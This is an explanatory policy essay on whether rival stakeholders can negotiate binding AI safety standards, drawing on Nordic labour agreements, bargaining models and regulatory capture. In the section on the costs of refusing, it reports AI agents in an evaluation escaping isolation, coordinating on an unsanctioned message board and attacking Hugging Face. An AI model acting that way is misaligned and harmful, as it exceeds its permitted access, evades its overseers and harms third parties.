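# Negotiated standard-setting between rival stakeholders as a template for AI safety norms

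## What a negotiated safety standard is, and why it is proposed for AI labs

A negotiated safety standard is a safety rule that parties with opposed interests agree on among themselves, rather than one that a single authority imposes. For example, employers and unions negotiate how much dust or solvent a worker may breathe, and manufacturers, insurers and inspectors negotiate how electricians should wire a house. The parties disagree about how much safety is worth paying for and who should pay, and they often doubt each other's figures, but they still produce rules that people follow, some for generations.

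Some researchers and policymakers now propose the same method for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is unclear whether parties that distrust each other can write safety rules for these labs that are both binding and technically sound. A rule is binding if labs face consequences for breaking it, and technically sound if following it lowers the risk. A rule can easily have one quality without the other, as when experts draft a careful code that nobody has to obey or a legislature passes a strict law that regulates the wrong thing.

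### Standards, norms, regulations, and three ways to bargain over them

A standard is a document that sets out requirements, or a method of measurement, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether somebody has met them. On its own, a standard is voluntary. A norm is a looser expectation about conduct that members of a group share and enforce through approval and embarrassment. It need not be written down. A regulation is a rule that a public authority issues under statutory powers and backs with penalties.

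In practice, norms and legal requirements can overlap. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's intended uses and shortcomings, began as a norm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes their adoption as uneven. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a large developer can now meet some of its legal disclosure duties under California's frontier AI law by publishing a model card.

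Bargaining over such rules takes three main forms. The first is the tripartite body, in which government, employers and workers each hold seats. Norway has many of these. The Norwegian Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion's *Tripartite Cooperation in the Labour Sector* describes a council, chaired by the head of the Labour Inspection Authority, in which officials discuss inspection campaigns and new regulations with the social partners (the organised employers and unions that bargain with each other). The social partners only advise on labour law, however. The state consults them and then issues the regulation itself, so they cannot veto it.

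A multistakeholder body is open to several kinds of interest, usually without fixed blocs. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American non-profit, runs committees of this kind for the National Electrical Code. Manufacturers, electricians, inspectors and insurers sit on them, and no single interest may hold more than a third of the votes. Standards committees generally aim for consensus, which means the absence of sustained opposition from an important interest and does not require unanimity. The code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, as states and cities across the United States have done.

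Negotiated rulemaking is a US procedure in which a committee of representatives from the groups a rule would affect drafts the rule, and a federal agency then puts the draft through the usual public comment process. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration used it to write a rule for cranes on building sites. The committee, which included contractors, unions and crane manufacturers, agreed on a draft in 2004, and the agency issued the final rule in 2010.

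### Who writes the rules for frontier labs in December 2026

AI labs mostly write their own safety standards, under laws that require them to publish those standards and follow them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, and extends whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A framework must explain how the company assesses its models for catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it secures its systems, and who in the company is responsible for this work. The company must review the framework every year.

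California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same criterion. The Illinois law goes further in one respect by requiring an independent third party to audit safety practices every year, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* while the bill awaited signature. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

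These laws let each lab choose its own tests and decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity, but it defines these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail.

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. Five companies have evaluation agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, according to CSIS. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, an external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called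 the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

There are many proposals for something firmer. OpenAI published a blueprint in June that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would write the state laws into federal law, bar states from legislating separately and strengthen CAISI. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Senator Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December.

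### The case against leaving it to the labs, or to an agency

Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired one of the working groups on the EU code, says companies should not "grade their own homework". The history of the state laws partly supports his complaint. California's legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators included the same duty in an early draft of their bill and removed it after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the heavier bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law, and that the measures everyone accepts are only a minimum. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* finds that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do.

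AI labs may not do what they claim. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities tied to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Such findings depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a poor result may reflect a failure to disclose as much as neglect. But failure to disclose is itself a problem when the public has no other source of information.

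VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for shared limits on frontier development. They read this as an admission that the companies "don't trust themselves, or each other". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure that every lab complies. As in other industries, a firm that takes precautions its rivals skip loses ground to them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and start-ups cannot. His objection would apply equally to a negotiated standard if only the large labs negotiated it.

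One reason not to leave setting standards to a regulator is that much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims.

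New York's drafting of the RAISE Act shows the dilemma in practice. One version singled out distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of larger ones, most likely because the Chinese firm DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable one. CSIS points out that an equally powerful small model built another way would not have been covered. The legislators dropped the clause. Other governments may be no better placed. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found most of them reasonably well supplied with institutions but weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

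A government could, however, close part of the knowledge gap by paying for experts and requiring labs to give it access, and CAISI already tests some models before release. The main alternative to a negotiated standard is a well-funded agency with inspection powers, and the evidence so far doesn't rule it out.

Bargaining over AI safety rules is also already under way. CSIS describes the same few companies, academics and civil society groups working on one text after another in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels. In the American statehouses they bargain by lobbying, without allotted seats or an agreed procedure for settling disputes about evidence. The labs know the most about their models and have the strongest motive to slant what they disclose, so a formal process would seat them opposite people who have reason to challenge them and the power to reject a weak text.

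### From a reason to bargain to a rule that holds

Every negotiated standard goes through the same six steps. An exposure limit, the highest concentration of a substance permitted in workplace air, is a useful example.

1. The parties need a reason to bargain. An employer who can ignore the union at no cost will usually do so. What each party gets if the talks fail is its fallback, and the better the fallback, the more the others must offer.
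2. They gather evidence. Toxicologists report the concentrations at which people fall ill, and engineers report what better ventilation would cost.
3. They agree a text, which needs more than a number: how to take the sample, over how many hours, with what exceptions, from what date.
4. The text acquires legal force. A regulator may adopt it, or a collective agreement or a contract may refer to it.
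5. Somebody enforces it, by measuring the air and fining the employer or stopping the work.
6. The parties revise it when new evidence arrives or the industry changes its methods.

Current AI arrangements cover parts of this sequence. The White House accord has parties and a text but does not reach the fourth step; it suggests only that turning its promises into law "may make sense" over time. SB 53 has legal force, but each lab writes its framework alone, and the law then holds the lab to it.

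Three tests bear on whether the full sequence would work for frontier labs. The first is whether it resists capture, which happens when an industry controls, in practice, the regulator or standards body meant to restrain it. A captured process can seat every interest and answer every comment and still produce the text the industry would have written alone. One way to check for capture is to ask what the labs had to accept that they did not want. By that measure, it is a bad sign that two state laws lost the third-party evaluator and a better sign that Illinois kept it.

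Speed is the second test. The crane rule took six years to go from draft to final version, and AI models change much more in that time than cranes did. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing international standards on AI risk management, two of which date from 2023, mainly address systems built for particular tasks, because committees largely developed them before general-purpose models arrived. A standard for frontier labs would have to be quick to write and amend.

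The third is enforceability, meaning that someone outside the lab can detect a breach and impose a penalty that outweighs the lab's gain from it. A promise to "implement robust controls" is unenforceable, even if the lab makes it sincerely, because no inspector could tell whether the lab had broken it.

A process that does well on one of these may do worse on another. Adding seats for consumer groups or independent scientists makes the process harder to capture but slows agreement, and a lab will fight harder over each clause when the penalties are heavier.

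### Where the comparison with workplaces may fail

Workplace hazards fall largely on people who take part in the negotiations, directly or through representatives. A union that accepts a lax limit on solvent vapour will face complaints from members with damaged lungs. The state AI laws, by contrast, concern events that cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and most of the victims would have no connection with any lab. Lab employees do have a stake, and VandeHei and Allen report that some at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether. But nobody elected them to speak for the public, and it is unclear who could. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South are conspicuously absent from the present process, although the harms would also reach countries that do not take part.

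Measurement is the other large difference. An air sampler gives a reading that both sides can check. For AI, legislators have resorted to using the amount of computation in training as a proxy for danger, and their thresholds differ tenfold. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations and California's at 10²⁶. What a model can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for anticipating misuse to be immature. Qiao and colleagues add that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still not understood well enough.

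Workplace negotiators have also had to deal with poorly measured hazards. Asbestos kills decades after exposure, and employers disputed the science for much of that time. Some AI risks are easier to measure than others. Evaluators can test whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, and get a usable answer. They have much less to go on when assessing whether a future model will escape human control, and a standard that works for the first risk may be of little use for the second.

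One workplace exposure limit may cover thousands of employers, whereas only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models. This small number makes the bargaining parties easy to assemble, but it also means that a single lab's refusal could end the talks. Developers of smaller, downloadable models might also never join.

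## Bargaining power: why employers and unions agreed, and what would bring AI labs to the table

Scandinavian employers also refused to bargain at first. Many Danish employers in the 1890s did not accept that workers had a right to strike, and they wanted to remain "master of their own house", according to Eurofound's *September compromise marks 100th anniversary* (1999). They agreed to bargain when fighting the unions cost too much. Employers in Norway and Sweden did so partly because the state was ready to impose its own rules. AI labs are under less pressure of either kind, although several events in 2026 have made it harder for them to keep refusing.

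### Costly conflict and the threat of law

Danish unions used a tactic called the turn-screw. They struck one firm in a town, and once its owner was under heavy pressure, they spread the strike to the next. Employers responded by locking out every worker in the trade in that area, so that even a small strike was expensive for the union. In 1898 each side founded a national confederation, and in April 1899 a minor dispute among carpenters in Jutland drew both in. By the end of May the employers had locked out workers in 11 trades across building and the iron industry. They had misjudged the unions, which received support from abroad and food from Danish farmers. The lockout lasted more than three months, and about 3 million working days were lost.

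The September Compromise ended the dispute. The employers kept the right to direct and divide the work, and the unions secured their members' right to organise. Strikes and lockouts remained lawful, but they required a three-quarters vote and notice to the other side two weeks ahead and again seven days ahead, which ended the turn-screw tactic. While the agreement ran, no firm or union could escape it by resigning from its confederation. According to the Confederation of Danish Employers' *DA's history*, the Principal Agreement of 1960 updated the same text.

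Norway took longer. *Three Norwegian Varieties of a Nordic Model* (Heiret, 2012) dates the breakthrough to 1907, when metalworkers and paper-mill workers signed national agreements. Liberal governments then took an interest in labour disputes, and a 1915 act created a state mediator and procedures for compulsory arbitration. After 1921, with prices falling and unemployment high, employers demanded wage cuts. Lockouts and strikes spread, and the government restricted the right to strike. The economy began to recover in 1931, and a public committee tried to bring the two sides together. In 1935 employers and unions signed the Basic Agreement, which restored the 1907 bargain in which employers recognised the unions' right to negotiate and unions recognised management's right to run the workplace. The Labour Party formed its first stable government in the same year.

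The threat of legislation is easiest to see in Sweden. When the Social Democrats took office in 1932, their plan for economic recovery relied on construction, and a building strike in 1933–34 put it at risk. *The Swedish Trade Union System* (Kjellberg, 1990) describes what followed. The employers' confederation, SAF, announced that it would widen the dispute into a large lockout. The government threatened coercive measures, and the union confederation, LO, made the building unions call off the strike. In 1935 a government commission advised the two confederations to write their own rules for industrial peace. If they failed, the state would step in. They began talks in 1936 and signed the Saltsjöbaden Agreement in 1938.

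Both sides had reason to fear a statute. The employers expected the Social Democrats to govern for a long time and to legislate in the unions' favour. The unions worried that legislation would make them superfluous. In 1934 LO had opposed a government proposal to extend collective agreements to non-union workers, because workers who got union terms anyway might not join. The employers gave up little at Saltsjöbaden. They accepted rules on notice of dismissal that, in Kjellberg's account, only formalised common practice. In return the unions refrained from using their influence over the government to get favourable laws.

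Historians still argue about who drove this process. *Origins of the Swedish Wage Bargaining Model* describes how Swenson shifted attention from class conflict to particular groups of employers, who he thought had pushed for centralised bargaining. Employers were divided. Exporters resented the high wages in building because their own workers demanded the same, so they supported the building employers in 1933–34. But the five largest exporters were later much more sceptical about the Saltsjöbaden talks than firms that sold domestically. AI labs may be just as divided.

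### What made the agreements hold

Nordic labour agreements carry a peace obligation, which forbids strikes and lockouts over an agreement's terms while it is in force. Without one, either side could resume the dispute at any time, and the agreement would be worth little. For an employer, the obligation is the main benefit of signing, because it allows a period of uninterrupted production. Swedish law allowed such stoppages until 1928, when parliament passed an act to end them and workers held a huge one-day strike in protest. The act also required unions and employers' associations to try to restrain their own members.

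In the same year, parliament set up a labour court to decide whether a party had broken an agreement. The court rules on what existing agreements mean, but the parties still settle the terms of new ones through negotiation, mediation and, if necessary, a strike. Denmark, Norway and Finland have labour courts too.

The third requirement is that the people who sign can speak for nearly everyone affected. According to *The Nordic Model of Industrial Relations* (Kjellberg 2023), 70% of Swedish employees belonged to a union in 2021, 87% worked for an employer that belonged to an employers' association, and 88% were covered by collective agreements. In Norway, about half of employees are in unions and 65% are covered by an agreement. Membership alone was not enough, because some Swedish unions let their members vote down deals that their negotiators had accepted. In 1941, LO required its affiliated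 unions to give their executives the final say.

Firms outside the employers' associations could undercut members. Sweden has no legal mechanism for extending an agreement to outside firms, but a union may strike against one until it signs, and other unions may join in sympathy. Such conflicts are rare, presumably because firms expect to lose. Norway and Finland extend some terms to outside firms by law.

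### How safety entered the bargain

Safety became part of the Swedish system in 1942, when LO and SAF signed a health and safety agreement and set up the Joint Industrial Safety Council. The council spread information and helped companies organise safety work. Thörnquist writes in *The Silicosis Problem in the Swedish Iron and Steel Industry* that both sides thought self-regulation gave better results than legislation, and that the employers especially wanted to avoid legislation.

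The council had a poor early record on silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. In the 1930s the physician Torsten Bruce examined 2,500 workers exposed to the dust and found the disease in about 24% of them, including 20–40% of those in the steel industry. The council began work in practice in 1945 and spent its first decade mainly on accidents. Thörnquist explains the neglect partly by cost, because preventing disease usually took expensive investment. It was also harder to say who was responsible for an illness that appeared 20 or 30 years after the first exposure.

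A labour shortage changed employers' minds. After the war, foundry workers could move to engineering firms, which offered better conditions and higher wages, and the iron and steel employers began to study dust because they could not recruit. Government surveys followed in the 1960s, after long pressure from the unions. One survey of more than 1,000 sites found that in most of the industries it covered, over half of the workforce breathed air above the recommended limit of 0.2 milligrams of silica per cubic metre. The state then issued general regulations on dust prevention and required annual measurements in dusty trades. New cases fell sharply from the 1980s, though partly because many dusty workplaces had closed. The workers had a seat on the council throughout, but it helped them little on this issue until they could leave or get the state to act.

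In Denmark the state acted first. A 1954 law required safety committees in dangerous factories, but their worker representatives acted mainly as deputies of the labour inspectors and monitored their colleagues' behaviour, according to Dyreborg's *Safety Matters Have Become Too Important for Management to Leave it Up*. As occupational health became a political issue in the 1960s, the government asked the main union and employer organisations to draft a reform. Their 1972 proposal included a national Working Environment Council and separate councils for particular trades, all with employer and union members. *Still Corporatism in Scandinavia?* (Blom-Hansen 2000) recounts how the municipalities, which were fast becoming large employers, then demanded seats, which they got, and a part in running the new occupational health service. A broader Working Environment Act took effect in 1977.

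Norway's parliament passed a Worker Protection Act in 1936, a year after the Basic Agreement, so there too employers and unions worked alongside a statute. Today the Norwegian Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion lists several councils in which four union confederations and four employers' organisations take part. The prime minister chairs one on the economy and incomes, and the labour minister chairs another on labour and pension policy. A third advises the national institute that researches occupational health. There are also joint programmes for industries where exploitation is common. The councils only advise, but their members can expect the government to listen because the same organisations negotiate most of the country's wages.

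### The shadow of hierarchy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whose *Games Real Actors Play* appeared in 1997, used the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for negotiations like those at Saltsjöbaden. Hierarchy here means the state's power to impose decisions on everyone in its territory. Private parties negotiate in its shadow when they expect the state to impose a rule if they fail to agree. They usually know their trade better than legislators, so they can often find terms that both prefer to the likely statute. The threat of legislation also weakens a party that hopes to win by stalling, since delay now leads to a law rather than the status quo.

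Sweden offers a rough before-and-after comparison. In 1928 a conservative government called unions and employers to a conference on industrial peace and encouraged them to cooperate voluntarily. The joint body it produced stopped working after a few years. In 1938 the same two confederations reached agreement after a commission's warning. The comparison is imperfect because the depression and the shooting of five workers at Ådalen in 1931 also hurt the first attempt. But Kjellberg finds the same pattern in 1997, when Swedish manufacturing unions and employers agreed on bargaining procedure under a threat of state regulation.

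The threat of legislation has to be believable, which requires a government that can legislate and seems willing to. Such a threat isn't always necessary, since exhaustion can also lead the parties to agree, as it did in Denmark's settlement of 1899. The threat also doesn't guarantee a good rule, because it gives both parties a reason to keep the state out, and they can do that by agreeing on a text just strict enough to satisfy the legislature.

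### A worked example

John Nash's 1950 bargaining model shows how the terms of a deal depend on each side's fallback, meaning what it gets if there is no deal. In a simple example, a lab and a negotiator for the public bargain over the strictness of a safety standard, x, which runs from 0 (no requirements) to 1 (the strictest conceivable). The lab's payoff is 10 − 8x, because strictness costs it money, and the public side's payoff is 10x. Nash showed that the only settlement that meets a few conditions of fairness and efficiency is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

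Suppose that if the talks fail, the lab gets 6, because it can carry on much as before, and the public side gets 0. The lab's gain from a deal is then 10 − 8x − 6, or 4 − 8x, and the public side's gain is 10x. The product of the two gains is 40x − 80x², which is highest at x = 0.25.

Now suppose that a statute is likely if the talks fail and would leave the lab with only 2. The product becomes (8 − 8x)(10x), and the outcome doubles to 0.5. If the statute would also protect people, giving the public side 2 without a deal, the product is (8 − 8x)(10x − 2) and the outcome is 0.6.

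| If the talks fail | Lab's fallback | Public side's fallback | Strictest rule the lab would accept | Laxest rule the public side would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab carries on as before | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A statute burdens the lab but protects nobody | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A statute burdens the lab and protects people | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With linear payoffs, the outcome always falls halfway between the strictest rule the lab would accept and the laxest rule the public side would accept. Nobody enacts the statute in any of the three cases, so its prospect alone changes the outcome, as it did in Sweden. The difference between 0.5 and 0.6 suggests that a government improves the public's position by becoming competent to regulate, even if it never regulates.

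The model leaves out most of what makes bargaining hard. It assumes that the two parties know each other's payoffs and settle at once. Danish employers in 1899 did not know how long the unions could hold out, and they found out only through a dispute in which 3 million working days were lost. A lab knows far better than anyone else what a safeguard would cost it, and has a motive to exaggerate. Fallbacks can also change in practice, since a lab that lobbies successfully against a bill improves its own fallback before the talks begin. The model also omits rival labs and the people outside the negotiations who bear the risk, and it assumes that both sides keep their word. Finally, x measures only strictness, so a standard could score 0.6 and still regulate the wrong thing.

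### Why Swedish employers left the state boards

If fallbacks determine the terms, an agreement should become less stable when they change. In the second case above, the lab settles at 0.5 and receives 6. If the threatened statute then fails to pass, the lab's fallback returns to 6, so it gains nothing by staying in the agreement and can demand a new deal at 0.25.

Something like this happened twice in Sweden, and the unions moved first. By the end of the 1960s their members wanted more say at work, which employers refused to concede. Union leaders could turn to a friendly government, and in the 1970s parliament passed laws on job security, co-determination and the working environment. This broke the 1938 understanding and helped mobilise the employers.

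In 1991 SAF withdrew its several thousand representatives from the boards of state agencies, including the safety board. Johansson's *Undermining corporatism* draws on SAF's archive to explain why. SAF's chairman, Ulf Laurin, complained that its representatives were "hostages" who usually lost the vote. Its president, Göran Tunhammar, objected that when the safety board issued rules that went beyond its legal powers, officials answered that the parties had agreed to them. By then SAF had other ways to exert influence. It had set up a lobbying unit in 1978, along with a think tank, and the staff paper behind the withdrawal rated lobbying and campaigning as more effective. SAF's leaders also expected the unions to lose their seats once the employers left, and the unions did lose them when parliament restructured the boards in 1992.

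The political scientists Rothstein and Bergström argue instead that the boards had lost power to officials during the 1980s, so SAF was putting in more and getting less influence. Johansson replies that the people who drove the decision described the boards as powerful and wanted to break the unions' hold on them. His documents are strong evidence about those people, but he also says they were long a minority within SAF. The colleagues who went along with them may have done so because they thought the boards no longer mattered much. Both explanations imply that SAF had come to see leaving the boards as better than staying.

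SAF ended other arrangements at about the same time. It left central pay bargaining, mainly so that each sector could set pay to suit its own needs, according to Eurofound's *Merger creates Confederation of Swedish Enterprise*. In 1992 it also ended the central agreement on the working environment, according to Eurofound's *Report proposes increased employers' responsibility for occupational healthcare*.

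Even so, employers and unions went on bargaining sector by sector, and some sectors kept their own safety agreements. The joint safety council of 1942 still exists as Prevent, and the employers' confederation, LO and a body representing white-collar unions own it together, according to Prevent's *For a better working day*. Eurofound's *Social partners agree improved occupational injury insurance scheme* (2001) reports that the same parties improved their jointly agreed insurance for injuries at work that year. Swedish law still requires a safety committee in any enterprise with 50 or more employees. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia run by the EU's safety agency, adds that the state authority sends draft safety rules to employers and unions for comment, then adopts the rules itself.

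The arrangements that lasted were either useful to both sides, like training and insurance, or required by law. Shared power over decisions did not last, because one side thought it could do better without it. An advisory body replaced the voting seats on the labour market board. According to Blom-Hansen's summary, Rothstein and Bergström found from interviews that the organisations then took more radical positions and mostly just stated them. They no longer needed to compromise, because no decision depended on their agreement. The members of an advisory council for AI safety could easily behave the same way.

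### What it would cost an AI lab to refuse

A lab that stayed out of negotiations today would keep nearly everything it has, and could still choose its own tests under the state laws. In the example's terms, its fallback is probably closer to 6 than to 2, though several events since July have lowered that fallback somewhat.

The most serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result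 of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

A judgment for California would attach a financial cost to weak safeguards. It would also make a negotiated standard more attractive, because a lab that followed rules its critics helped write would have a better defence than one that followed only its own. But the case could take years or end in a settlement that leaves the legal question open, and it threatens OpenAI much more directly than it does the other labs. The break-in may matter more for its effect on legislators, who can now cite an actual incident.

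Pressure also comes from inside the companies. In an open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, as foundry workers were in post-war Sweden, so the signatories could have leverage. But they addressed the government, and a letter puts little pressure on an employer unless its signatories are prepared to leave or stop work. No organisation like a Nordic union can call a strike across several labs at once.

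Chief executives have called for more restraint than one would expect if strictness only hurt their labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September and followed it with a legislative plan in November. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call. A small change to the example can explain this. Suppose a standard binding every lab lowers each lab's payoff by half as much, because no rival can gain by cutting corners. The lab's payoff is then 10 − 4x. With the original fallbacks of 6 and 0, the outcome is 0.5, the same as under the threat of a burdensome statute, but the lab ends up with 8 instead of 6. A lab in that position would want a common rule even without a threat.

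The executives calling for a shared limit may not mean it. They commit to nothing until somebody proposes a particular limit, and each company will prefer terms that hurt its rivals more. The White House accord of September resembles the Swedish conference of 1928. In both cases, a government sympathetic to business brought the parties together and asked them to cooperate, but put little pressure on them to do so.

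International competition weakens the labs' incentive to agree. If a standard binds only American labs, Chinese rivals can still cut corners, and strictness again puts the American labs at a disadvantage. A November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models with downloadable weights, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Fear of losing ground to China also makes legislators more reluctant to act, which weakens the threat of a statute. Sweden's exporters had the same worry about foreign competitors and were the employers least keen on Saltsjöbaden, but it covered them because they belonged to SAF.

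No association binds AI labs as employers' associations bound Nordic firms, so a lab can decline to take part. If its competitors accept a strict standard, it can offer customers faster progress while sharing the public credit for the industry's caution. Nordic negotiators dealt with this problem in different ways. Denmark had a rule against resigning, Sweden had sympathy strikes, and Norway and Finland extended agreements by law to employers that had not signed. The public side in an AI negotiation cannot strike, so it would depend on the state to apply the agreement to labs that had not signed.

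An AI safety group would also struggle to offer the labs what employers got from the peace obligation. The equivalent for a lab would be a few years without new legislation or lawsuits. LO could offer something close to that in 1938 because it had influence over the governing party and could choose not to use it. An AI safety group cannot stop Illinois from passing a bill or California from suing. Congress could, by barring the states from legislating separately, as OpenAI's June blueprint proposes. But this is the most valuable thing the public side has to trade. If Congress grants it before the labs have agreed to a standard, the labs' position without a deal improves and they have less reason to negotiate one.

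## Capture: how a regulated industry comes to control the standard

The bargaining model in the previous section is based on the assumption that whoever negotiates for the public wants what the public wants. That may stop being true once talks begin. A firm that faces a strict rule can accept it, fight it, or try to win over the people who write and enforce it, and winning them over often costs the firm the least money.

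Capture is hard to prove, yet Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists see it behind almost any regulatory failure. One of their examples is an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested party expected them to. Stronger evidence would show who shaped the text of a particular rule and how. The three cases below come closer to that, because one left letters and minutes in government files and the other two went to trial.

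### Four routes to control

The most direct route is votes. An interest that fills enough seats can pass or block whatever it likes.

Industry can also gain control more slowly, through money and staff time. Standards committees rely on volunteers, so the work falls to people whose employers can spare them, and those people also end up holding the offices. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) describes a consumer group on the other side of this imbalance. The Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, where one of the two worked in the early 1980s, had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. Critics of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act make a similar complaint about who can afford to attend.

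An industry's control of information matters most when the committee has no laboratory or inspectors of its own, because the committee then depends on what the industry chooses to send.

The last route to capture is a shared outlook, which requires no bad faith. Officials who deal with the same few firms every week tend to see problems as those firms do, and most people would rather avoid a fight. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) discusses a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that agencies prosecuted less if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time, and recruited many of them from that industry. A regulator of frontier labs would probably fit this description closely. But the same conditions help honest cooperation, since people who meet repeatedly can learn to trust each other. Rotating inspectors or limiting their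 discretion protects against capture but makes that cooperation harder.

### How a regulator stops punishing cheats

Ayres and Braithwaite study this dilemma with a game that the political scientist John Scholz had applied to pollution control. A firm and a regulator meet repeatedly. Each time, the firm either complies in good faith or evades the rule, and the regulator either enforces flexibly or insists on every detail. Good faith and flexibility count as cooperation, while evasion and rigid enforcement count as defection. Each side has four possible payoffs:

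- T, the temptation payoff, if it defects while the other side cooperates
- R, the reward, if both cooperate
- P, the punishment payoff, if both defect
- S, the sucker's payoff, if it cooperates while the other side defects

Scholz gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma between a firm and its regulator. If both cooperate, the firm spends $2 million on a clean process of its own design, and the regulator gets 100 tons of sulphur a year removed from the air. If the firm cheats a flexible regulator, it spends only $1 million and removes 50 tons. The regulator can also cheat, by letting the firm install its new process and then demanding the equipment in the rulebook as well. That removes 125 tons and costs the firm $4 million. If both cheat, the firm spends $3 million and removes 75 tons. In a single encounter, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up worse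 off than if they had cooperated.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each side plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Whether cooperation lasts depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that combines a player's patience with the chance of another round. A player who defects for good gets T once and P from then on, which is worse than a steady R if δ is greater than (T−R)/(T−P). A player who defects every other round gets T and S in turn, which is worse than a steady R if δ is greater than (T−R)/(R−S). Cooperation lasts only if δ exceeds both values. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they are 0.5 and 0.67, so δ must be above 0.67. A lab that expects the next two years to settle who leads the industry may care too little about later rounds to meet that condition.

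In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a regulator is captured to the extent that it cares about the firm's payoff as well as its own. They give the firm's payoff a weight α and the regulator's original payoff a weight 1−α, so the regulator is independent at α = 0 and wants exactly what the firm wants at α = 1. To keep the algebra simple, they assume both sides have the same four payoffs.

A partly captured regulator gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1−α to its own. If the firm complies, over-enforcing gives the regulator T and the firm S, which the regulator values at αS + (1−α)T. Being flexible gives both sides R, so the regulator stops over-enforcing once α exceeds (T−R)/(T−S). If the firm cheats, looking away gives the firm T and the regulator S, which the regulator values at αT + (1−α)S. Retaliating gives both P, so the regulator stops punishing cheats once α exceeds (P−S)/(T−S).

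| With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | S = 0 | S = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator stops over-enforcing when α exceeds | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Regulator stops punishing cheats when α exceeds | 0.2 | 0.56 |

With S = 0, a regulator that grows more sympathetic to industry stops punishing cheats before it stops harassing honest firms. At α = 0.3, it lets cheats off but still harasses honest firms. With S = −4, a regulator with the same α punishes cheats and leaves honest firms alone, so a little sympathy for industry has improved its conduct. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. It is possible here because the regulator loses so much by tolerating a cheat that only strong sympathy would lead it to do so.

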